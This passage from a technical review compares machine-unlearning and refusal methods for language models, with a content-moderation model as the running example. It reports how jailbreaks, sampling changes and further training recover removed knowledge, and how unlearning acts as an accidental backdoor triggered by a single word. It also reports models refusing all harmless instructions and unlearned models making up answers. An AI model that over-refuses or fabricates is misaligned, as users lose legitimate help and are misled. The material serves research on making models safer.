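where h is the updated model's activations at one chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's, u is a random vector of length 1, c sets how far to push and β sets how firmly to hold the rest in place. In practice, the developer does the following:

1. Pick a layer and draw u at random, once.
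2. Run a forget-set passage through the model and measure how far its activations are from c · u.
3. Run a retain-set passage, usually from Wikipedia, through the updated and original models and measure how far apart their activations are.
4. Adjust the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce both distances, and repeat with new passages.

The random vector has to stay the same throughout. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried a close variant of RMU on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights. With a fixed vector, Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every step, the pushes largely cancelled out and accuracy fell only to 53.1%.

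The model card *Zephyr RMU* reports how the original method affected the same model. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on dangerous biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cyberattacks, where guessing would score 25%. On MMLU it fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

### Why recognition may survive RMU

RMU trains a model to disturb its activations on dangerous text but not on Wikipedia, so the model must be able to tell the two apart. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* argues that the method works largely by flooding the activations with "junk" when the context is hazardous. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and restored a significant part, but not all, of its dangerous knowledge.

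RMU changes only three layers, so in a model with 32 layers the other 29 stay as they were, along with any facts they store. This makes it plausible that the model still recognises the subject because most of its knowledge of the subject is still there.

The argument shows that the signal remains, but not that the model can use it. Li, Pan and colleagues report that linear probes could not recover the unlearned knowledge from the activations. But a probe that only had to detect the subject would probably do very well, since RMU pushes the activations for all dangerous text towards the same point. A company could attach such a probe to the model, but if it asked the model itself to label a dangerous text, the later layers would receive mostly noise.

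Pushing everything to one point also removes distinctions within the subject. Text about making a vaccine and text about making a virus more contagious may end up with nearly the same activations, even though a moderator has to treat them differently. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes a gentler target called PINT, which only requires that the final activations on forget-set text carry no information about the next token. The paper proves that

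dependence ≤ K · (RMU's forgetting term),

where dependence is a statistical measure of how much the activations reveal about the next token, and K is a constant that depends partly on the size of the activations. Driving RMU's forgetting term to zero therefore achieves what PINT asks for, but it also wipes out differences that have nothing to do with predicting the next token. PINT can leave those in place. In one of the paper's examples, the model can still represent different occupations, such as actor and literature professor.

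Other researchers have tried to make RMU more selective. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) weights each part of the activations by its importance to the forget set, so that training mainly shifts the important parts. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on two models. These benchmarks measure what a model knows, so better results on them don't show that the model has become better at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones.

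### When one word sets off the noise

If RMU trains a model to react to a subject, a harmless question that merely mentions the subject might set off the same reaction. Dang, Hoang and colleagues tested this by replacing one of the wrong answers in general-knowledge questions from MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the biology forget set. The correct answer stayed the same, and a person who knew it would hardly notice the change.

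Unlearning made Zephyr models much less accurate on the altered questions. Accuracy fell by 19% after RMU, by about 30% after a variant that adapts how strongly it pushes the model's activations, and by between 28% and 58% after methods that work on the model's output, including NPO.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. Unlearning creates one by accident, because it teaches the model to link words from the forget set with disrupted activations. They conclude that these methods hide knowledge rather than erase it. Their theory also predicts that a stronger push makes the model more fragile, and accuracy on the altered questions did fall as they increased c.

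Here the model's recognition is imprecise. It has learned to associate certain words with a forbidden subject, but not to tell whether a question is about that subject. A moderation model with this fault could fail on a news report about Covid or a user's complaint about vaccine rumours.

The researchers reduced the problem by adding a little random noise to the original activations that the model must match on the retain set. This makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those from a stray word. Adding noise recovered 34% of the lost accuracy for RMU and more than 80% for two of its variants, with little change in scores on WMDP or the normal MMLU questions. Too much noise made accuracy fall again.

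The models were also tested on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, where Zephyr scored 45.2 before RMU and 45.1 after. Unlearning biology and computer security therefore barely changed its performance on toxic language, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the forget set consisted of toxic language.

### Changes to refusal

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the random target vector with directions for concepts such as truthfulness, sentiment and refusal. The models still lost most of their dangerous knowledge, but their behaviour also changed in line with the concept.

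With a refusal-related target, Llama 3 8B went from refusing 3.8% of harmless instructions to refusing all of them. Yet its WMDP accuracy fell from 58.7% to 31.8% and its MMLU accuracy only from 63.8% to 62.5%, so a developer who checked just those two benchmarks would have thought the unlearning had gone well. Another version of the method had the opposite effect, making a model that had refused nearly every harmful request refuse almost none. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. This measure is crude, but the changes are too large to be explained by its crudeness.

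A random target had little effect on refusals, and geometry suggests why. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues prove that if u is a random direction in d dimensions and v is the direction of some concept, then

|u · v| ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−(d − 1)ε² ÷ 2).

In a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the overlap between a random direction and the refusal direction is below 0.05 at least 98.8% of the time. Pushing the activations in a random direction is therefore unlikely to move them much towards or away from refusal.

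That is only partly reassuring about RMU. When the researchers pushed activations towards a random target, they measured refusals of harmless instructions, which rose from 3.8% to 4.8% in Llama. They tested refusals of harmful requests with a different method, which barely unlearned anything when given a random direction. The results therefore don't show whether ordinary RMU weakens refusals of harmful requests. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an online write-up of smaller experiments, found that a model treated with RMU refused less often than the original.

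A random target can also disrupt simple labelling. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues had models judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In one run with a random target, Mistral 7B gave no usable answer for 93.2% of the positive reviews, although it had previously answered all of them. In another run it handled nearly all the negative reviews normally, and Zephyr didn't have this problem. One bad run doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason for the moderation company to test labelling on ordinary posts after every round of unlearning.

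### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues, who introduced circuit breakers in 2024, also disrupt activations but give them no fixed destination. On harmful text, training minimises

max(0, cos(h, h₀)),

where h and h₀ are the new and original activations. The push stops once the new activations are at right angles to the old. On the retain set, training minimises the distance between h and h₀, much as RMU does. At the start of training only the disruption counts. The weight on the retain set then grows until the two are equal at the end.

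The retain set contains ordinary conversations and, for a model that already refuses harmful requests, examples of those refusals. The other set pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, which training has to disrupt while keeping the refusals. Without the refusals in the retain set, training could disrupt everything the model writes after a harmful request, including refusals.

This comes closer to the moderation company's goal than RMU does, because it separates producing harmful text from responding to it. But neither part of the objective rewards the model for labelling harmful text correctly. To train a moderator, the retain set would probably need a third kind of example, a harmful post followed by the right label. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking also made models much worse at answering questions about dangerous biology abstracts in the prompt. That helps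 to stop misuse, but it suggests that the method can damage a model's ability to understand text it is given, as well as its recall.

### Using the model's own judgement of a concept

Gandikota and colleagues' concept erasure, also from 2024, uses the model's ability to recognise a subject in order to remove its ability to write about it. The original model predicts each next token three times: normally, with a prompt that presents the text as the work of an expert in the dangerous subject, and with one that presents it as the work of a novice. The method combines the predictions into a new target,

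q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · [p(y | x, novice) ÷ p(y | x, expert)]^η,

where x is the text so far, y is the next token and η sets the strength. By Bayes' rule, the fraction reflects how much more the model associates the token with a novice than with an expert. Suppose a technical term normally has a probability of 0.2, which rises to 0.3 with the expert prompt and falls to 0.03 with the novice prompt. If η is 1, its new weight is 0.2 × 0.03 ÷ 0.3, or 0.02, before rescaling. A word such as "virus", which both would use, hardly changes.

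Training then adjusts the model to match these targets on dangerous text, while other terms in the objective keep its writing fluent and its behaviour on unrelated text unchanged. In one version of their paper, Li, Pan and colleagues used a similar contrast to choose their target vector. They subtracted the activations for "You are an expert at [subject]" from those for "You are a novice at [subject]".

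It makes sense for a moderator to know about as much as a novice about dangerous subjects, since recognising the subject takes little expertise. But novices miss dangerous questions asked in technical language. Distinguishing novices from experts makes less sense for toxic language, because writing a slur takes no expertise.

### Protecting understanding and refusals

Gradient ascent can also include explicit protection for the abilities that a developer wants to keep. Eraser, an early method of this kind, minimises

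L = max(0, γ + F) + H + R.

F is the average log-probability of a set of harmful answers, so reducing it is gradient ascent on the loss for those answers. The forgetting stops once that loss reaches the limit γ, which Lu and colleagues set to 2. H measures how far the model has drifted from the original when it answers ordinary questions about things mentioned in the harmful answers, such as "What is potassium nitrate used for?" R measures how far its responses to the harmful requests have drifted from the original's refusals.

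Lu and colleagues used an uncensored model to answer 520 harmful requests, then trained Llama 2 7B to forget those answers. During training, they put random text around each request to imitate a jailbreak. Unlearning reduced the success rates of three kinds of jailbreak from 20% to 0.5%, from 25% to 3% and from 41% to 8%, while average accuracy on seven general benchmarks stayed at about 64%.

Training the model to refuse known jailbreaks protected it about as well as Eraser did, but it then refused to answer "What are the hazards of firearms?", which the model trained with Eraser could still answer. This is only one example, but the entity questions are meant to preserve this kind of distinction.

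Eraser probably protects a model partly by teaching it not to comply with a certain kind of request, and may not work mainly by removing knowledge. Lu and colleagues found that gradient ascent on random strings of tokens also protected the model, even though such strings contain no harmful facts to forget. Protection that comes from teaching the model not to comply would depend on the model still recognising the requests.

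Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, protect useful knowledge by freezing the weights that seem to hold it. They run ordinary instructions through the model and give every weight W a score of

I = |W · ∂L/∂W|,

where L is the −log p penalty on the correct answer. This resembles the score that Orgad and colleagues used to find the weights behind harmful answers, but here a high score means that a weight matters for normal use. They rank the neurons (the model's small internal units) by their average scores, freeze the top 80% and apply gradient ascent to the rest. It worked best in layers 8 to 12.

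The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. The first three columns show how often attacks succeeded, and the last gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Method | Optimised strings | Rewritten prompts | Altered sampling | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.04% | 18.65% | 91% | 61.24% |
| Training on refusals | 1.92% | 6.54% | 77% | 60.14% |
| Eraser | 3.46% | 7.88% | 71% | 60.90% |
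| Circuit breakers | 3.65% | 7.50% | 72% | 61.06% |
| Constrained Knowledge Unlearning | 2.69% | 5.96% | 69% | 61.18% |

Constrained Knowledge Unlearning did best overall among the unlearning methods, but the margins were small. Changing how the software picks tokens, with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), still got past every method at least 69% of the time. That figure may overstate the danger, because the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the reply lacked a stock refusal phrase. Nonsense from a model that had lost the knowledge would therefore count as a harmful answer.

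The same measure makes it hard to compare the two papers. Lu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when GPT-3.5 judged the reply harmful, and the attack success rates they reported for the original Llama 2 were mostly higher than those reported by Li, Shi and colleagues.

Neither paper tests whether the model can still label harmful text. Eraser protects two related abilities, understanding the things involved and refusing. Constrained Knowledge Unlearning protects the weights that matter for a set of ordinary instructions, which may not include spotting a hateful post or a dangerous procedure. A moderation company could instead score the weights on labelled examples of harmful text, so that recognition would count as useful knowledge. Li, Shi and colleagues also say that their models sometimes struggle to give nuanced explanations in complex or ambiguous cases, where a moderator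 most needs them.

### Forgetting everything outside one subject

Any forget set leaves out some kinds of harm, so Exclusive Unlearning, a method from Sasaki and colleagues, does not use one. It specifies only what the model should keep, such as medicine, and removes as much as possible of everything else.

The model first writes a wide variety of text, which serves as a sample of what it knows. Training then lowers the probability of that text, while ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions and answers preserves the chosen subject. The forgetting term works because, for text x that the model writes itself,

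average of log p(x) = KL(p ‖ uniform) − T · log V,

where KL measures how far the model's predictions are from uniform, T is the length of the text and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. T and V are fixed, so lowering the left side pushes the predictions towards uniform. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each would end up with a probability of about 0.00001, and the model would write gibberish. To prevent this, the software checks how close the predictions are to uniform and, if they are close enough, returns a fixed refusal.

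The table compares methods on two models that were meant to keep their medical knowledge. Sasaki and colleagues used the same fixed refusal for gradient ascent and Eraser.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: medical accuracy | Jailbreak success | OLMo 2 7B: medical accuracy | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.9% | 18.1% | 50.6% | 29.2% |
| Medical fine-tuning only | 45.0% | 60.3% | 48.0% | 45.9% |
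| Preference training (DPO) | 50.1% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 28.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 47.0% | 25.5% | 46.3% | 42.1% |
| Eraser | 45.0% | 0.7% | 45.8% | 45.1% |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 44.7% | 0.1% | 47.5% | 0.3% |

Gradient ascent reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests to zero on both models, but many jailbreaks still worked. Eraser stopped nearly all jailbreaks on Llama but did badly on OLMo, so its success on one model doesn't guarantee success on another.

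Sasaki and colleagues looked at the activations to see why. Gradient ascent had affected the region containing plain harmful requests, but a jailbreak moved some requests towards the region for ordinary text, where the model still answered. The unlearning worked only when the model recognised the request as harmful. Exclusive Unlearning doesn't depend on this recognition, because a disguised request for a weapon still looks nothing like a medical question.

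The drawback is that the model now separates medicine from everything else and no longer separates harmful from harmless, so it gives the same fixed reply to a request for a bomb recipe as to a request for a poem. OLMo's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 0.4% on grade-school mathematics and from 44.2% to 23.1% on MMLU, slightly below guessing.

Many of the general questions the model still answered were about health or biology, presumably because they resembled the medical examples. A dangerous question about a pathogen might get through for the same reason. The paper's tests used general harmful requests, so they may not have covered this case.

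A moderation company could choose labelling posts as the ability to keep during unlearning. The retain set would then contain hateful posts with their labels, and the company would want to mask the loss on the posts, so that the model trained only on predicting the labels and didn't also learn to write the posts. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would suit a single-purpose moderation model much better than a general assistant.

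### Removing only what is specific to the harm

Barez and colleagues point out that further training often restores what unlearning has removed. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) attributes this partly to which directions in the activations the unlearning method changes.

When dangerous biology text was run through Llama 3.1 8B, the directions along which its activations varied most corresponded to common English words and to broad terms such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks". The top 50 directions accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text from the same field, so changing them damages ordinary knowledge. Lower-ranked directions responded to narrow technical details. Of the change that existing methods made within the directions studied, 33% to 41% fell in the top 50, compared with about 6% for RepSelect.

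RepSelect computes a gradient-ascent update and then shrinks the parts of it that lie along common directions. If a is a vector that goes into the update, the method replaces it with

a′ = a − Σ (1 − s_min ÷ sᵢ) · (a · vᵢ) · vᵢ,

where the vᵢ are the 512 strongest directions, sᵢ is the strength of each and s_min is the smallest of those strengths. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps only 5% of its share, while the weakest of the 512 and everything outside them stay the same. Before computing the update, the researchers temporarily add a few weights that bring out the unwanted behaviour, so that the method has something to act on. This made no difference for dangerous knowledge, which the model showed anyway, but it helped with harmful tendencies that safety training had already suppressed.

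Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other unlearning methods on three models. They tested dangerous biology, cyberattacks, facts about real people, harmful answers about animal abuse, and flattery of the user. They stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a small fixed amount, then trained the models further to see what they relearned. RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of the other methods. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1–2% of the original.

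The strict limit on disruption explains some of this lead. RMU and NPO reached the limit when they had hardly changed Llama's knowledge of biology, whereas RMU had removed most of Zephyr's measured knowledge when RMU's developers allowed more disruption. The comparison shows which method removes the most knowledge for a given amount of disruption, but some developers might accept more disruption.

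Removal also worked much better for knowledge than for tendencies. In Llama, the probability of a correct answer on dangerous biology was 0.017 after RepSelect and rose to 0.033 after further training. For animal abuse, the figures were 0.128 and 0.178. Sondej and colleagues describe the lasting effect as a reduction of about 13% per token, and point out that over a 50-token answer this leaves 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of the original probability. But that is the probability of one particular answer, and a model can express the same cruelty in many other words.

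RepSelect looks promising for preserving recognition because it mostly leaves alone the broad directions, such as those for "virus" and "outbreaks", that a model would need to notice the subject. It may do less to preserve finer judgements, since the narrow details it removes could be needed to tell a dangerous protocol from a routine one. The researchers did not test either kind of recognition. They also left out jailbreaks because their setup used no refusal training, so it isn't known whether a model treated this way would decline a dangerous request or make up an answer.

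## Getting a clear refusal once the knowledge is gone

A model that has lost its knowledge of a subject still has to respond when someone asks about it. Whether it writes nonsense, makes up an answer or refuses depends largely on the unlearning method.

In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked several unlearned versions of a Llama model what the parents of one of the invented authors in the TOFU question set did for a living. The right answer was that the father was a real estate agent and the mother a doctor. After gradient ascent, the model wrote a string of quotation marks and stray letters. After NPO, it mentioned a consultant. After a simplified version of NPO, it made the father a doctor and the mother a locksmith. A version trained to prefer refusals said it wasn't sure.

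A nonsense answer reveals nothing harmful, but the user can't tell whether the model has declined or broken down. Made-up answers are worse because people may believe them. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked a model unlearned with RMU about Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market because of severe cardiovascular risks. The model made up a description of the drug. A made-up answer can also contain part of the truth, as when the Llama model said the father had the mother's real profession.

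RMU alone rarely leads to a refusal. Gu and colleagues took about 1,200 questions from the biology part of WMDP and asked them without the answer options. The model refused 1.9% of them before unlearning and 1.4% after.

### Why a refusal doesn't prove removal

A developer can get many more refusals by fine-tuning a model to reply "I don't know". But Gu and colleagues found that a model trained this way still did well on the multiple-choice version of the questions it refused, so it had kept much of the knowledge.

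A model that had lost the knowledge also often dropped its refusals when questioned. When the researchers applied RMU first and the "I don't know" training afterwards, the model refused 63.4% of the questions. They then asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know, and it refused both times on only 26.2% of all the questions. This follow-up is an imperfect test, since a model that says yes to everything would pass.

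Adding "I don't know" to the options of a multiple-choice question can mislead too. Models unlearned with gradient ascent often chose it when it came last, but they chose the last option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". With the options in random order, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather sentence 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

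### Refusing when the energy is high

Yang and colleagues try to connect the refusal to a measurement of whether the model has an answer. Distinguishable Deletion takes the raw scores z, from which the model computes the probability of each token, and combines them into a single number, the energy:

E = −T · log Σ exp(z ÷ T),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary and T is a constant, equal to 1 in the main experiments. A high score for any token lowers the energy. The researchers read low energy as a sign that the model has a definite answer, and high energy as a sign that it is choosing words more or less at random.

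The table gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, where the model refuses if the energy is above −6.

| Scores | Highest probability | Energy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1, 0 | 99.9% | −10.0 | Answer |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | −2.4 | Refuse |
| 0, −8, −9, −10 | 99.9% | 0.0 | Refuse |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 25% | −11.4 | Answer |

The first two rows show the intended behaviour, but the last two show a weakness. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, while energy also depends on their overall level. A model with the scores in the third row has as much knowledge as one with the scores in the first, yet it refuses. Training could therefore raise the energy by lowering every score, without removing any knowledge.

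The method works as follows:

1. For each token position, split the original model's scores into the higher and lower halves of the vocabulary, and compute the energy of each half separately. The lower half gives a minimum energy m₁ for forget-set text, and the higher half gives a maximum energy m₂ for retain-set text.
2. Train the model with the penalties max(0, m₁ − E)² on the forget set and max(0, E − m₂)² on the retain set, together with ordinary training on the retain set.
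3. Set the refusal threshold halfway between the average minimum and the average maximum.
4. When a user asks something, let the model draft an answer and average the five highest token energies in it. If the result is above the threshold, replace the draft with a refusal from a prepared list.

In a Llama model with 3 billion weights that had unlearned ten invented authors, the energy threshold was −20.61. Answers about the erased authors had an average energy of −12.08, and the lowest was −15.63. Answers about other authors averaged −29.15, and the highest was −23.88, so the threshold separated the two groups completely. In a larger Llama model, the check caught every question about the erased authors, even with prompts designed to get around refusals, while the best method that did not change the weights caught about 96%.

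The training also seems to have removed knowledge, not just lowered the scores. On Zephyr, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 25.7% on dangerous biology and from 39.2% to 27.4% on cyberattacks, both close to chance. But MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.5% to 52.6%. RMU did worse in the same comparison, at 49.4%, though its own model card reports a much smaller loss.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the replies out of 10, and their method scored about 8.7 where RMU often scored below 1. Part of the gap comes from the rating criteria, which give credit for mentioning the user's question, and every refusal on the prepared list repeats it. The refusals are clear, but many give copyright, privacy or policy as the reason, depending on which refusal is picked at random. A developer would want to rewrite the list for dangerous subjects.

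High energy is supposed to indicate missing knowledge. But the model has learned to produce it for certain authors and not for others, so it must still recognise those authors in some way, much as a model treated with RMU must recognise dangerous text. Measuring the energy on questions whose answers the model never knew could show how much it reflects missing knowledge, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. The check, like a guard model, gives no protection once the weights are published.

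### Training for honest ignorance

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, build the refusal into the model itself. Their goal is honest ignorance, in which a model has lost the knowledge and says so. They set three conditions:

- The right answer should no longer stand out among the alternatives. It shouldn't always come last either, because someone could then find it by picking the least likely option.
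- The model should admit that it lacks the information, and not make something up.
- It should keep answering questions about everything else.

The method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation, works on models that handle both images and text. It trains one copy of the model and keeps a frozen copy of the original as a teacher. Each of the three conditions has its own training signal, and the method applies all three signals at once.

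To make the model forget, the method applies the NPO penalty only to the tokens that contain the answer. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it penalises only the name.

To learn to refuse, the model writes eight answers to each question about an erased person. The teacher is told in its prompt that it has no information about the person. It then gives probabilities for the next token at each point in those answers, and the model learns to match them. If the model has already written "Jasper", the teacher may still give "Norwood" a high probability, so the software removes the erased answer from the teacher's probabilities and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If "Norwood" had a probability of 0.6, every other token's probability would be multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5.

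To retain its knowledge of other people, the model also answers questions about them. The teacher guides it in the same way, but now has the right answer in its prompt. Training uses four of these questions for every question about an erased person.

The researchers tested the method on invented people, each with a portrait and a biography, and erased 5% of them. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-weight model, when they left out parts of the method. The forced test allows no refusals, and guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o-mini rated the quality of the refusals from 0 to 5.

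| Version | Erased people | Erased people, forced choice | Refusal quality | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.7% | 64.2% | – | 59.8% |
| Full method | 5.0% | 15.8% | 4.42 | 62.3% |
| Without forgetting | 42.5% | 50.0% | 4.10 | 49.2% |
| Without refusal | 53.3% | 58.3% | 1.09 | 60.2% |
| Without removing the answer from the teacher | 16.7% | 21.7% | 4.50 | 57.0% |
| Without retention | 3.3% | 8.3% | 5.00 | 2.2% |

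The version trained without the forgetting signal refused well but could still answer many of the questions correctly. Telling the original model to reply "I don't know" had a similar effect. The model refused every question but scored 43.3% when forced to choose an answer.

The forgetting signal also did little without the refusal signal, lowering forced accuracy only from 64.2% to 58.3%. Most of the knowledge disappeared only when both signals were active, although Chen and colleagues present them as separate channels.

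The first condition seems to hold for these questions, although the full method's 15.8% accuracy is below chance. A score that low might mean that the model had learned to avoid the right answer, but always choosing the option it ranked last would score only 24.2%, and averaging over different orders of the options raised accuracy to 27.7%.

The effect is weaker when the questions change. On a separate set with reworded questions and altered portraits of the erased people, accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 40.0%. In open answers, the overlap with the correct text fell from 0.613 to 0.080 on the original questions but only from 0.354 to 0.329 on the altered set. A refusal would share few words with the right answer, so the model probably kept answering many of the altered questions. Smaller Qwen and LLaVA models showed the same pattern. In another test, rewording alone didn't bring the knowledge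 back (accuracy stayed at 3.9%), so the altered portraits may be responsible.

This suggests that the model refuses because it recognises a particular face or portrait, not because it detects that the knowledge is missing. The model refused only about 1% of questions about other people, so it must have kept enough information to tell the erased people from the rest. When an altered portrait weakened that recognition, some of the supposedly erased knowledge came back.

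### Removal and obfuscation

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, get refusals without training on any. They distinguish removing a fact from obfuscating it, which means burying it under false or irrelevant information. Their measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p · log p,

taken over the possible answers. It is 0 when the model is certain and log 5, or 1.61, when it finds five answers equally likely. After removal, the entropy should be about as high as in a model that never saw the fact. Obfuscation shifts probability from the true answer to a few false ones, so the entropy stays lower, and a question that rules out the false answers may bring the true one back.

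Their method, DF-MCQ, flattens the model's answers to multiple-choice questions:

1. Have a model write 20 passages about the person to be forgotten, and turn them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. The developer doesn't need to know the right answers.
2. Train the model to give every option the same probability, by minimising the KL divergence between its predictions and a flat distribution. With five options, a model that gives 90% to one option and 2.5% to each of the others has a penalty of 1.15, which falls to 0 when each has 20%.
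3. On questions about 100 celebrities, train the model to keep its original predictions.

The table compares this with an obfuscation method that inserts the name of the person to be forgotten into passages about other people. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the people were real and had Wikipedia pages.

| Test | Original | Obfuscation | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses open questions | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
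| Correct on multiple choice (guessing: 20%) | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Says yes to true statements | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Says yes to false statements | 30–48% | 100% | 58–66% |
| Correct on related harmless questions | 76.7% | 73.1% | 63.2% |

The obfuscated model gave New York City as the birthplace of the writer Benedetto Varchi, while the answer from the model trained with DF-MCQ was that it could find no information about him. Obfuscation also caused errors in related facts, such as placing Rantzau, the German birthplace of another person targeted for erasure, in the state of New York.

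Some knowledge may remain after DF-MCQ, although Sun and colleagues conclude that the method truly removes it. The model still answered yes to true statements more often than to false ones, but with only 23 true statements, the difference may be due to chance. DF-MCQ also lowered accuracy on related harmless questions by more than 13 percentage points, far more than obfuscation did. The researchers say there is no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning.

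Of the three methods, DF-MCQ comes closest to producing refusals caused by missing knowledge. Its training contains no refusals, so they seem to come from the model's earlier tendency to answer that it doesn't know when it is uncertain. A model without that tendency might guess instead. The refusal rate also depends partly on tuning, because the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person.

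The uncertainty also depends on the model recognising whom the question is about, since it has to stay confident about everyone else. A user might get around the uncertainty by describing the person without naming them.

### From people to dangerous subjects

Removing a model's knowledge of a person is easier than removing its knowledge of a dangerous subject. A person has a name and a limited number of relevant facts, and most questions about them have short answers. A question about making a virus more contagious may contain no name, and its answer may be a long procedure, so Forget-Aware Self-Distillation would have no short phrase to penalise. DF-MCQ would need questions covering a whole field, and the developer would have to separate those that matter only to an attacker from those that a vaccine researcher might ask.

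Even the usual forget sets don't cover their subjects well. *SHRED* (2026) compared the correct answers in WMDP with the documents that researchers commonly use for unlearning. Only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers shared a longer keyword with those documents. The figure for biology was 92.9%, but many of those matches were coincidental. Much of the knowledge that WMDP tests must therefore come from other text.

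*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that WMDP tests whether a method suppresses a capability, not whether it removes facts about particular people or things. The paper's method, which redirects activations while the model runs, worked for both. On WMDP, it reduced the model's accuracy on cyberattacks from 43.1% to 26.5% and lowered its MMLU score by less than one point. A method that makes a model forget people can therefore also work on dangerous subjects, but these results are little evidence of whether the model will refuse clearly. Yang and colleagues also measured only accuracy when they tested their method on dangerous subjects.

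Gu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on refusals with ReVa, a method they developed for dangerous biology. They take a model already unlearned with RMU and use 20 prompts it refuses to find the direction in its activations associated with refusal. They then train the model much as in RMU, but push its activations for dangerous text towards this direction instead of a random one. The model refused 60.9% of the dangerous questions when first asked, and 45.4% both then and after a follow-up. When they started from a model unlearned with BLUR, a variant of RMU, the figures were 64.3% and 63.0%.

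More than a third of the questions still got no refusal at first. ReVa may also cause over-refusal, as a similar target did in experiments by Dang, Nguyen and colleagues. Gu and colleagues report refusal rates only for dangerous questions, so developers should also check harmless ones, especially in biology. Developers who train from scratch can instead filter tokens and then use ordinary refusal training, though the evidence for this comes from medicine.

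Training a model to say it doesn't know how to write toxic language is a poor goal. A model that can label a slur evidently retains knowledge of slurs, so its refusal should state that it won't write one.

None of these experiments tested whether the models could still label harmful text reliably. If a moderator pastes in a dangerous procedure and asks what kind of harm it could do, the model might refuse as if the moderator had requested the procedure. With Distinguishable Deletion, the moderation company could switch off the energy check for labelling, but that would help only if the model could still give a reliable label after training.

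## Keeping the knowledge and guarding its use

After unlearning, a moderation company cannot be sure that its model still recognises the content it has unlearned. The company could instead keep the knowledge in the model and control how the model uses it. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in image search in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*. They argue that unlearning reduces unwanted results but also limits a model's ability to tell safe content from unsafe, and they propose replacing unlearning with what they call awareness.

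### Sorting unsafe images instead of forgetting them

The researchers start from CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into embeddings, lists of numbers that position each item in a shared space. Training places each image near its caption, so a search tool can match a caption to pictures by finding the nearest images. CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs, some of them unsafe, and a search can return similar material. Safe-CLIP, a version trained to unlearn unsafe content, moves the embeddings of that content towards safe regions, so that even an unsafe query should return something safe.

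The new model, HySAC, gives unsafe content a region of its own. It learns from 165,000 sets of four items: a safe image, its caption, an unsafe image and its caption. The unsafe pair is a variation on the safe one, so a set might contain two men talking in a street and two men fighting there. Training arranges the four by their distance from the centre of the space:

safe caption < safe image < unsafe caption < unsafe image.

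Each item counts as a more specific case of the one before it. To enforce this, the method gives an item q a cone that opens away from the centre, and penalises the next item if it lies outside. The cone's half-angle is

ω = sin⁻¹(0.2 ÷ (√κ · ‖q‖)),

where ‖q‖ grows with the item's distance from the centre and κ sets how curved the space is. With κ at 1, the half-angle is 30° when ‖q‖ is 0.4 and about 6° when it is 2, so general items have wide cones and specific ones have narrow cones. The space is hyperbolic, which means that the room available grows much faster with distance than in ordinary space. That suits a hierarchy with many specific items at its outer edge.

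To redirect an unsafe query, the software moves the query's embedding straight towards the centre until it reaches a boundary based on the average distance of safe items. It then returns the nearest item. Because the embedding keeps its direction, the result should still be relevant. With a different boundary, the same procedure finds unsafe items.

The table shows how often the first result was the right one. In all rows but the first, the search could return both safe and unsafe items.

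| Query | Right result | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | Its own image | 36.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% |
| Unsafe caption | The safe image from its set | 2.0% | 8.0% | 30.5% |
| Unsafe image | The safe caption from its set | 4.6% | 19.1% | 42.1% |
| Unsafe caption | Its own unsafe image | 68.4% | 47.7% | 81.1% |
| Unsafe image | Its own unsafe caption | 67.1% | 32.1% | 80.5% |

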